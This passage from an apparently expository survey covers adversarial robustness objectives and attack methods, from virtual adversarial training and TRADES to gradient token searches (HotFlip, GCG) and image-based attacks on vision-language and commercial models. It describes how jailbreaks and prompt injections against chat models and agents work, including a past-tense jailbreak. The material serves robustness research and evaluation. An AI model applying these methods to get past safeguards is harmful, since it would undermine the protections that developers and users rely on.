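It is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

The first gradient step fails with this objective, even though the objective looks like a small variation on attacking the predicted label. Suppose a classifier has two classes and gives its top class the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a score. A probability of 0.8 on the clean image corresponds to a score of about 1.39. The table compares the two objectives as the score changes.

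| Change in the score | Probability of the top class | Change in the loss on the top class | KL divergence from the clean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.595 | +0.295 | 0.095 |
| −0.1 | 0.784 | +0.0208 | 0.0008 |
| −0.01 | 0.798 | +0.0020 | 0.000008 |
| +0.1 | 0.816 | −0.0192 | 0.0008 |

At the clean picture, the loss on the top class has a slope of −(1 − 0.8) = −0.2. Each small drop in the score raises the loss by about a fifth as much, and the gradient tells the attacker which way to go. The KL divergence has a slope of zero there. Its growth is roughly

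KL ≈ ½ × 0.8 × 0.2 × (change in score)² = 0.08 × (change in score)²

so a change one-tenth the size produces a hundredth of the divergence.

The slope is zero because the KL divergence weights the loss on each class by its clean probability. Lowering the score raises the loss on the top class at a rate of 0.2 and lowers the loss on the other class at a rate of 0.8. After weighting by 0.8 and 0.2, both effects are 0.16, so they cancel. The effects cancel with any number of classes because the divergence is lowest at the clean picture. The fast gradient sign method would therefore compute a gradient of zero for every pixel and leave the picture unchanged. A virtual label that keeps only the top class includes only the first effect, so its slope is not zero.

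### Finding a direction without a slope

With no slope to follow, Miyato and colleagues look for the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most sharply. For a small change r,

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of pixels. For an MNIST digit, this table has 614,656 entries. The best direction is the dominant eigenvector of H, which is the direction that H stretches most, but computing it exactly would be far too slow to repeat for every picture in training.

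Power iteration finds the direction of greatest curvature approximately. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the starting direction contains equal parts of both, the ratio between the parts is 10 to 1 after one multiplication and 100 to 1 after two. The method fails only if the starting direction is exactly perpendicular to the one sought.

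The method doesn't need to compute H explicitly. Multiplying a direction by H gives the rate at which the gradient changes along that direction. The gradient is zero at the clean picture, so the gradient a tiny distance away in that direction is approximately proportional to that rate. The algorithm moves the picture by about a millionth of a unit in a random direction, computes the gradient of the KL divergence there, and rescales that gradient to length ε. Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough on their benchmarks and that more rounds brought no substantial improvement. Training took at most three times as much computation as usual.

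The curvature is the same in a direction and its opposite. In the two-class example, raising the score by 0.1 produces almost the same divergence as lowering it by 0.1, although raising it only makes the model more confident in its answer. An attack on the top class would always lower the score. The symmetry matters little for Miyato and colleagues, who want the output to stay stable in both directions.

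Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, avoid the zero gradient more simply. Their defence, TRADES, adds a little random noise to the picture so that the gradient is no longer zero, then takes ordinary signed gradient steps that increase the gap between the two outputs.

Virtual adversarial training reduced ordinary errors. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, the error rate was 1.36%, compared with 6.81% when Miyato and colleagues used random changes instead of the worst ones. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the rates were 14.87% and 18.56%. Even with all 60,000 MNIST labels, training with virtual labels gave a slightly lower error rate than training with the true ones (0.64% against 0.71%), though that gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. The method is still in use. *Semi-Supervised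 Learning for Lensed Quasar Detection* (2025) applies it to unlabelled telescope images, and *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) repeats the derivation for a classifier of radio signals.

### Stable but wrong

If a model gives a photograph of a cat an 80% probability of being a dog, virtual adversarial training trains it to keep predicting "dog" however an attacker alters the picture. This improves the training objective but makes the mistake harder to correct. An attack on the predicted label has a similar flaw, because it pushes the picture away from "dog", possibly towards "cat", and may count a corrected prediction as a success. The *DeepFool* measure of robustness is an average over the whole test set, so it includes misclassified pictures. CaffeNet, one of the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, misclassified 42.6%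 of the test pictures before any attack.

Used alone, an objective without true labels is trivially solved by a classifier that gives every image the same answer, because no attack can change its output. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which such a classifier is more robust than a perfectly accurate one. They place images on a line and divide it into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that gets every point right always has a boundary within the attacker's reach, so its error under attack is 100%. One that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

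They therefore split the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = error on unaltered pictures + share of pictures classified correctly that an attack can flip

TRADES uses true labels only in the part of its training loss that reduces errors on unaltered pictures. The other part needs no labels and keeps the network's output stable when a picture is altered slightly. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network classified 56.6% of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack that changed pixel values by up to about 8 grey levels, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower, at 84.9% against 87.3%.

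In practice the second part is often much larger. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the network of Mądry and colleagues. About 13 percentage points of its error under attack are ordinary mistakes, and the other 41 come from correct answers that the attack changed to wrong ones.

Uesato and colleagues tested training with few labels by keeping 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and removing the labels from 32,000 more. In place of the missing labels, they used both the KL divergence from the model's current output and fixed labels predicted by a classifier trained beforehand on the labelled pictures. Accuracy under attack reached 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when they restored all the true labels and 32.5% when they left out the unlabelled pictures. The stronger search also mattered, since with many gradient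 steps the KL objective alone did 6.4 points better than virtual adversarial training.

Uesato and colleagues also replaced half of the fixed labels with random wrong classes. Accuracy under attack fell by less than ten points, because the model can still learn from a mislabelled picture to keep its answer the same under attack. A classifier's mistakes do more harm, since they follow a pattern that the next model can learn. When they used a classifier's labels for training without any attack, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 0.78 points for every point of error in the labels. With enough unlabelled pictures, they expect adversarial training on predicted labels to produce a more stable copy of the first classifier, including its mistakes.

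## Why does generated text have no single correct label?

An attacker who doesn't know an image's true label can use the classifier's own prediction instead. This works because a classifier has a short, fixed list of possible answers, and any two of them contradict each other. Free text has no such list, and two different answers don't necessarily contradict each other.

Schwinn and colleagues define robustness broadly enough to cover both cases. If f(x) is the model's output on an input x, they look for the largest change in output that any permitted change to the input can cause:

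worst change at x = maximum of d(f(x), f(x′)) over all permitted inputs x′

Here d is a distance between two outputs. For an image classifier, d is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, and the permitted inputs are the pictures within the perturbation budget. The exact maximum of d is usually too hard to find, so researchers bound it. Any attack they find gives a lower bound, and a proof that no permitted input moves the output further than some amount gives an upper bound.

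Because the formula contains no true label, it can count a corrected mistake as a failure, as label-free attacks on images can. A researcher also has to choose a distance d and a set of permitted inputs, and both choices cause problems for free text.

### Many wordings of one answer

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of France, and the model can give only four replies. The table gives their probabilities before and after two attacks on the prompt.

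| | No attack | Attack that changes the wording | Attack that favours Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "It is Paris." | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "The capital is Paris." | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "Lyon." | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Loss on "Paris." | 0.69 | 3.00 | 1.05 |
| KL divergence from the original probabilities | 0 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Reply under greedy decoding | "Paris." | "It is Paris." | "Paris." |
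| Chance of a correct answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

An attacker who treats "Paris." as the true label would prefer the attack that changes the wording, because it raises the loss on that reply from 0.69 to 3.0. But the chance of a correct answer stays at 0.95, since all the lost probability goes to the two other correct replies. The attack that makes Lyon more likely raises the loss much less but quadruples the chance of a wrong answer. The KL divergence is computed over all four replies, yet it also wrongly ranks the wording change as the stronger attack.

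When an image classifier gives "cat" less probability, the difference has to go to classes that are not cats. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that an image in class 17 is not also in class 29, whereas a sentence usually means the same as many other sentences. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the wordings of a meaning:

p(meaning | prompt) = sum of p(reply | prompt) over all replies with that meaning

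The loss on the meaning "Paris" ranks the attacks correctly. It is 0.05 before the attacks, stays at 0.05 after the change of wording, and rises to 0.22 after the attack that favours Lyon.

The sum is easy to compute here because the table lists every reply. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the general task as deciding whether a reply belongs to the set of correct answers. A simple rule can decide this when only one string is correct, and often when the answer is a mathematical expression. But ordinary language allows so many paraphrases that nobody can list the whole set.

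Kuhn and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling replies and having a second model sort them into groups. Two replies belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. When they labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the second model was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. They wanted to measure a model's uncertainty, and occasional errors do little harm to an average. But an attacker who searches for the highest-scoring prompt could end up exploiting those errors.

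Some requests have no set of correct answers. A poem can be better or worse, but there is no agreed standard for calling it correct or incorrect.

### Distances between replies

Since exact matching fails, a researcher might measure how far apart two replies are, most simply by counting changed words. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The two sentences have no word in the same position but recommend the same treatment. Adding the single word "not" to the first sentence would reverse its advice.

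Rauba and colleagues instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their method assumes that distances between embeddings follow human judgements of similarity. It therefore relies on a second model to represent what a reply means, and that model can be wrong.

Sampling also makes replies vary without an attack. In the Paris example, two replies from the unattacked model differ in wording about 64% of the time and in meaning 9.5% of the time. A researcher who samples one reply before an attack and one after therefore can't tell whether the attack caused any difference between them. Comparing the full distributions would show whether the attack had an effect, but there are far too many possible replies to list.

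Rauba and colleagues therefore sample several replies to each of the two prompts. They measure how similar the replies to the original prompt are to one another and to the replies to the altered prompt. They then shuffle all the replies between the two groups many times and count how often a shuffle produces as large a gap. The test needs no correct answers, so it can detect a shift in meaning but not whether the replies got better or worse. It can also miss rare replies. If an attack makes a harmful reply appear once in 1,000 tries, a sample of 20 will miss it 98% of the time.

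Testing only the single reply from greedy decoding is worse. In the Paris example, it would flag the harmless attack and miss the one that favours Lyon. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that such tests overstate robustness and that sampling replies can change how models rank on safety. The definitions in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguish the distribution from the single decision, and resistance to the worst attack from the stability of the distribution under small changes.

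### Disagreement about harm

Many attacks on chatbots aim for a harmful reply, but people disagree about what counts as harmful more than they do about simple facts, such as the capital of France. Schwinn and colleagues note that the answer depends on culture, personal values and context. Many cases also fall between a clear refusal and clearly harmful content, such as a reply that agrees to help and then gives useless information. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge struggle to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which also makes errors.

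Developers also set different rules. Some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but Schwinn and colleagues point out that some models have no rule against it and may copy text without any attack. Such a model may score low because of its developer's policy rather than a weakness under attack, and readers can't tell which from an overall score that combines copyright with other harms.

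### Why text has no perturbation budget

An attacker who alters a factual question, like one who alters an image, must be limited to changes that keep the original answer correct. If the attacker changes "France" to "Italy" in a prompt asking for the country's capital, a model that replies "Rome" has made no mistake.

Unlike images, text has no natural unit for limiting the size of a change. A pixel's value can shift by 1/255 of its range without anyone noticing, but the smallest change to a sentence is a different character, which readers can usually see. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) observes that text has no standard distance like those for images, and that measuring the similarity of two sentences is a research field of its own.

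The reason for the limit doesn't apply to harmful requests. A chatbot's developer doesn't want it to explain how to build a bomb, whether the prompt is a plain question, a role-play or a very long document. Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful limit on the prompt exists for such requests, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Some even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless with an image classifier because the attacker could simply train it to be inaccurate.

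Without a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, attacks are hard to compare. Two image attacks with a limit of 8/255 face the same task, but no common scale compares a short string of odd characters with a long, persuasive conversation. Some successful attacks are also trivial, such as supplying a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it. The reply is harmful by most definitions, but Rando and colleagues say it reveals no meaningful new weakness. They know of no universal standard for excluding such prompts.

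Researchers also lose a useful check on their experiments. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed by substituting another picture, so if a defence survives such an attack, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt, so a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the search was too weak.

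### Tasks that keep part of the label

A language model used as a classifier, for example to sort film reviews into positive and negative, avoids part of the problem because it chooses one answer from a fixed list. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) therefore keeps the image definition almost unchanged. The attacker looks for an altered text within a distance ε of the original that the model assigns to a different class. The only remaining difficulty is defining the distance between texts.

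Multiple-choice questions also have one correct option, but the model chooses an answer instead of writing one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to choose without seeing the question, and it could often pick the correct option from the wording of the options alone. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%.

They also measured how closely different ways of grading difficult mathematics problems agreed with a rule-based check of the model's free answers, where 1 means perfect agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26, while a small model that compared each free answer with a reference answer scored 0.97. A reference answer can therefore serve much the same purpose as a label when a question has one specific answer, because the comparison can match "It is Paris." to "Paris."

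An attacker of a multiple-choice system also has to decide which output to attack. The simplest target is the probability that the first token is the correct letter, but the model may go on to write something else. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares scoring by the first token with scoring by the written answer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. One version of Llama 2 scored 34.9% by its first token and 43.1% by its written answer, and a version of Gemma scored 30.2% and 50.8%. So making the correct letter less likely may leave the written answer unchanged.

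Computer code has a more practical check, because anyone can run it. Two programs with no lines in common pass the same tests if they behave the same way. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes ReCode, a benchmark that alters coding prompts without changing their meaning and then tests the programs a model writes. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) explains that one of ReCode's measures takes the worst result over several randomly altered prompts. Trying a few random changes is a much weaker search than an attacker's, so the true worst case may be much worse.

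Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, look for the smallest change to a task description that makes a model's code fail. They report two distances for each model, which are how far the description can move before any failure occurs and how far away the nearest failure is. The two would be equal for images, but they can differ for text because there may be no other sentence to test between two neighbouring ones. In four older models, robustness was lower for complex tasks and for advanced topics such as multi-threading.

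Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Of 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, 2,184 failed the new ones, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. For one problem, the program had to convert passwords to text, but the original test only used passwords that were already text, and 25 faulty solutions passed.

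Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on details of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Because a test suite can accept wrong programs as well as reject correct ones, it is only a partial label.

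### Attacks on translation

A sentence has many correct translations, but researchers usually have only one human translation to compare against. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacks systems that translate or summarise text. It argues that if every possible output were a separate class, a targeted attack would have to hit one class among an almost infinite number, so it uses two other objectives instead.

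The non-overlapping attack tries to change the word at every position of the output. At each position, the attacker subtracts the highest raw score of any other word from the raw score of the original word, then tries to reduce the sum of these differences over all positions. Carlini and Wagner used a similar difference between raw scores on images. The keyword attack tries to make certain words appear anywhere in the output. For each keyword, the attacker works on the position where that word is closest to having the top score, skipping positions that another keyword already occupies.

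Cheng and colleagues tested both attacks on 500 English sentences, with an average length of 11.5 words, and a system that translates into German.

| Objective | Attacks that succeeded | Average number of words changed in the input |
|---|---|---|
| A different word at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword appears | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords appear | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords appear | 69.6% | 5.3 |

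A different word at every position doesn't guarantee a different meaning. "It is Paris." and "The capital is Paris." have no word in the same position, so a change from one to the other would count as a complete success under the non-overlapping objective. An attack can also change the meaning and count as a failure. Cheng and colleagues describe a German translation in which a policeman arrests protesters instead of helping them, where only one word is wrong. The keyword objective can capture this error only if the attacker thinks of that word beforehand.

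Altering the input can also change which outputs are correct. Cheng and colleagues limited the number of changed words and preferred replacements with similar embeddings, but they did not require the sentence to keep its meaning. In one example, the attacker wanted the German words for "dog sits" in the translation, and the altered English sentence contained the word "dog", so a translation that mentions a dog is arguably correct. Cheng and colleagues checked 500 altered inputs to the summariser and found that only 2.2% had switched between positive and negative sentiment, but a sentence can keep its sentiment and still describe something else.

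Michel and colleagues make this objection to much of the early work on translation. They propose that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. Their score adds two numbers between 0 and 1:

success = similarity of the altered source to the original + relative drop in the translation's similarity to the reference

A score above 1 means the attack damaged the translation more than the source. For example, suppose the altered source has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, and the translation's similarity to the reference falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The relative drop is 0.25, so the score is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15.

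They tested three ways of replacing three words in each sentence. The table gives the results for one French-to-English translation system.

| Permitted replacements | Similarity of the source | Relative drop in the translation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten words with the closest embeddings | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

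Judging only the output would have ranked the unrestricted attack first because it damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source about as much as the translation.

The similarity measure here, chrF, counts the short character sequences that two texts share. Its correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for the more common BLEU score. A score slightly above or below 1 therefore means little. Michel and colleagues also acknowledge that counting characters may favour attacks that swap letters, and they found signs of this in Czech and German.

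Their training experiment shows why an altered source sentence has to keep its meaning. They trained French–English systems only on altered sentences, paired with the original reference translations. Quality on unaltered sentences fell from 55.7 to 53.4 points when the attack could use any word, but only to 55.6 when it just swapped letters. The larger drop probably occurred because changing a source sentence's meaning makes its reference translation incorrect.

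### The whole problem or smaller ones?

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, the 2026 version of a paper by Rando and colleagues, argues that problems in the field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Without a formal goal and a limit on inputs, researchers can't prove that a defence works. Human attackers also still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. Evaluation has to show that a defended model remains useful, because a model could block every attack by refusing every request. Many leading models are closed systems that companies update without notice, so a second team may not be able to repeat a test.

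The success of some attacks is easier to judge than that of others. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The goal may be to make the agent send an email without permission, and a tester can check whether it sent one. Rando and colleagues accept that success is often clear in such cases, but the space of possible attacks remains vast.

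Rando and colleagues discuss four views that oppose their own. One is that the field is finally studying real threats, and that small pixel changes were always a simplification. Another is that preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, could be easier than classifying images. On this view, an image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain content. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

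The third view is that layers of filters and monitoring may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but say that complex, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. The fourth view is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that average resistance has probably improved, but resistance to the worst attack has barely changed. They recommend that each paper state whether it examines a real security risk or aims at scientific understanding, and they favour small, formal problems for scientific work.

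Schwinn and colleagues also favour small problems, such as testing whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Researchers could also train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists and can check the reply by looking for the key. In both tasks, the result depends on whether a particular string appears, however the model words the rest of its reply. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend reporting each kind of harm separately and comparing attacks on public leaderboards, using open models that do not change.

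They acknowledge that a model could do well on such tasks and remain easy to attack in practice. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when researchers changed the colours or simulated bad weather. People got past the safeguards of most leading language models at the time simply by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Automated attacks had not revealed this weakness, and a narrow benchmark would probably have missed it too.

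They also propose scoring an attack by how much it raises the probability of a reply chosen in advance. Researchers can calculate this score exactly without interpreting the text, but it is useful only if raising the probability of that reply also makes the output the attacker wants more likely.

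## How can an attack search over words?

An attacker has to choose a quantity to maximise and then find an input that makes it large. Finding that input would be difficult even if everyone agreed on the objective. Rando and colleagues note that good attacks on language models are hard to find even with an objective as simple as making the reply begin with a phrase of agreement.

A sentiment classifier for film reviews isolates the problem of searching over words. Every review has a true label, "positive" or "negative", so the attacker can use the same objective as for images, the loss on the correct label, but can't follow the gradient in the same way.

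### Why a word cannot move by a small step

A pixel's grey value can change from 120 to 121, but there is no equally small change to the word "good". A language model uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and all later layers work with those numbers. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding and use it to move the embedding a short distance, but the result matches no token in the table, so nobody could type it.

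*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. It used the max-norm, as for pixels, so the distance between two tokens is the largest difference between their embeddings in any one coordinate. The closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. The paper studies changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which are far too small to turn one token into another.

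An attacker could ignore the embedding table during the search and round the result to real tokens at the end. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that the rounding often moves the input so far that the attack stops working.

Trying every swap is slow because the attack has to run the model on each one. A 20-token review and a 50,000-token vocabulary allow about a million single swaps and nearly 500 billion pairs of swaps.

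### The gradient as a shortlist

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every swap at once. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token in the text is 1 and all the others are 0. If the vocabulary were just "good", "fine" and "decent", "good" would be (1, 0, 0) and "fine" would be (0, 1, 0). Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding, so the model's output doesn't change. But the gradient now has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including those not in the text.

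A swap lowers the old token's entry from 1 to 0 and raises the new token's entry from 0 to 1. The estimate is therefore

estimated change in loss = gradient entry of the new token − gradient entry of the old token

One run of the model and one gradient computation give this estimate for every token at every position. The fast gradient sign method uses the same linear approximation, but with a step of size ε instead of a whole-word replacement.

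Over such a large step the estimate can rank swaps wrongly. Suppose a review reads "The film was good", its true label is "positive", and a toy classifier looks only at the last word. It represents that word by two numbers, u and v, and computes the score

s = 1 + max(0, u) − max(0, v)

The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

| Last word | u | v | One-hot gradient entry | Estimated rise in loss | Actual score | Actual rise in loss |
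|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | −0.5 | −0.12 | | 2 | |
| fine | −2 | −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.19 |
| decent | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −1 | 1.19 |

The estimated damage from "fine" is six times that from "decent", but "fine" leaves the review classified as positive, while "decent" turns it negative. For the word "good", v is below zero, so a slight change in v has no effect, and the gradient doesn't capture the effect of raising v to 2.5. The estimate also exaggerates the effect of "fine", because the score stops falling once u reaches zero.

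Running the classifier on both candidates would correct the mistake. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidates and the real loss to choose among them. HotFlip relies more on the gradient estimates. It keeps several partly altered texts, recomputes the gradient after each change, and adds up the estimated gains. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack on chat models, also uses gradient estimates but checks the candidates with the real loss.

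Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly swapped single characters in news items to fool a classifier that sorts them into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, even counting only wrong answers that the classifier gave with at least 90% confidence. People classified the altered items almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% against 87.5%).

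Whole words were much harder to swap, because a new word can change the correct label. When attacking a sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and they did not replace common function words. They found only 41 adversarial examples, for 2% of the reviews the classifier had labeled correctly. That figure is weak evidence of how robust the classifier is, because the rules removed most candidates before the search began.

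Training the news classifier on real character swaps reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. Training it on small continuous changes to the character embeddings reduced the rate only to 87.4%, so resistance to small changes gave limited protection against character swaps.

### How good is the estimate in practice?

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on the harmless task of finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. For 50 features, they sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and measured the real effect of each. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranks, but the largest improvements clustered near the top, so the gradient carries some information. When they drew candidates from the model's own predictions instead, many of the useful ones had a middling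 or poor gradient rank.

*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that a language model handles badly, attributes errors in the straight-line estimate to distance from the current token. It therefore searches among tokens whose embeddings are close to the current token's.

The outcome of a text search also depends heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the best and worst runs differed by a median of 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Mądry and colleagues restarted their image attack many times, but their runs ended at similar losses. One failed run is therefore weaker evidence that no successful input exists for text than for images.

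### Searches that missed known solutions

In early 2023, automated text attacks mostly failed against chat models, and it was unclear whether the models were robust or the search methods were weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two leading search methods, ARCA and GBDA. Each searched for up to 30 prompt tokens that would make the model begin its reply with a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. On Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid such language, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

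Carlini and colleagues then tested both methods on problems with a known solution. The idea comes from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), which plants an adversarial example in a defended model and checks whether the attack finds it. The new test used harmless text and GPT-2, a small older model. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but a few unusual openings make it write something else, such as a closing bracket. The researchers tried up to a million openings by brute force and chose outputs with a probability of about one in a million. They then tested whether each search method could find an opening that produced the same output. The table shows how often each method succeeded, first with as many tokens as the known solution and then with more.

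| Tokens the search could set | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force had already found an input that solved each of these problems. The two search methods missed most of those inputs, even though GPT-2 is easier to attack than a chat model.

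Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of objective but altered a picture instead of the text. A vision-language model takes both text and pictures as input. Its image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which enter the language model alongside the word embeddings. These numbers don't have to match any token, and the attacker can compute a gradient from the reply back to each pixel. Projected gradient descent with at most 500 steps succeeded every time on all four systems tested. One of these, Mini GPT-4, passes its pictures to a copy of Vicuna whose weights its developers left unchanged.

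This comparison suggests that the search is the main obstacle, but the two attacks also differed in other ways. The picture attack had no limit on the size of its perturbation, and a picture has far more adjustable values than 30 tokens do. Some of the numbers a picture can produce may also have no equivalent in text. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that better text searches would succeed.

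Later attacks have borne out the conjecture. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their searches to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original reports for most had given attack success rates near zero. Against two of the defences, built to stop prompt injections, attacks from a fixed collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search in which a language model proposed the changes succeeded more than 95% of the time.

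Gradients still help less with text than with images. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend searches that work on the text directly. By their figures, the gradient attack GCG queries the model about 256,000 times to choose 20 tokens.

### Attacks through pictures today

Models that also accept pictures remain easier to attack through the picture than through the words. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models using only the image encoder, which holds 1.6% to 18% of each model's weights. Their targeted attack moves a picture's encoding towards that of a randomly chosen picture, and their untargeted attack moves it away from its starting point. The distance from that point has no slope to follow at the unaltered picture, so they first add a little noise, much as TRADES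 does. A separate language model then judged the descriptions each model wrote. The table gives success rates at a budget of about 13 grey levels.

| Model | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to the targeted attack. But the untargeted attack, with the same encoder, budget and number of steps, destroyed the model's description of nearly every picture.

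An objective can also work well on the stand-in model used to build an attack but poorly on the target model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Pang and colleagues tried to make models describe a picture with a sentence chosen in advance. They altered the picture using a stand-in model and compared two objectives. One matched the picture directly to the sentence, and the other matched it to an image generated from the sentence. On one stand-in model, the direct objective raised the picture's similarity to the sentence to 0.57, compared with 0.30 for the other. But when they showed the altered pictures to BLIP, a captioning model, its captions had a similarity to the sentence of 0.48 under the direct objective and 0.76 under the other, compared with 0.45 without an attack.

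Transfer attacks still work on leading commercial models. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, altered pictures by up to 16 grey levels so that a model would describe a different picture of their choosing. They computed the changes on five open image encoders. They also trained a network to propose a starting point for the search, replacing the usual random noise, and kept the objective and the budget the same.

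| Model | Success from a random start | Success from a learned start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 72.1% |

Even with pictures, a better search finds attacks that a standard one misses. Halving the budget to 8 grey levels had a larger effect. In tests on six open models with three encoders, it reduced the average success rate from 69.0% to 25.4%, even with the learned start. These attacks aim to make a model misdescribe a picture, whereas Carlini and colleagues sought toxic replies.

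### Asking the model for directions

Many commercial systems return only text, so an attacker can't see whether a small change has moved the model's probabilities. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried asking the model to rate its confidence, from 1 to 100, that a picture contained a dog. The answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to guide a search.

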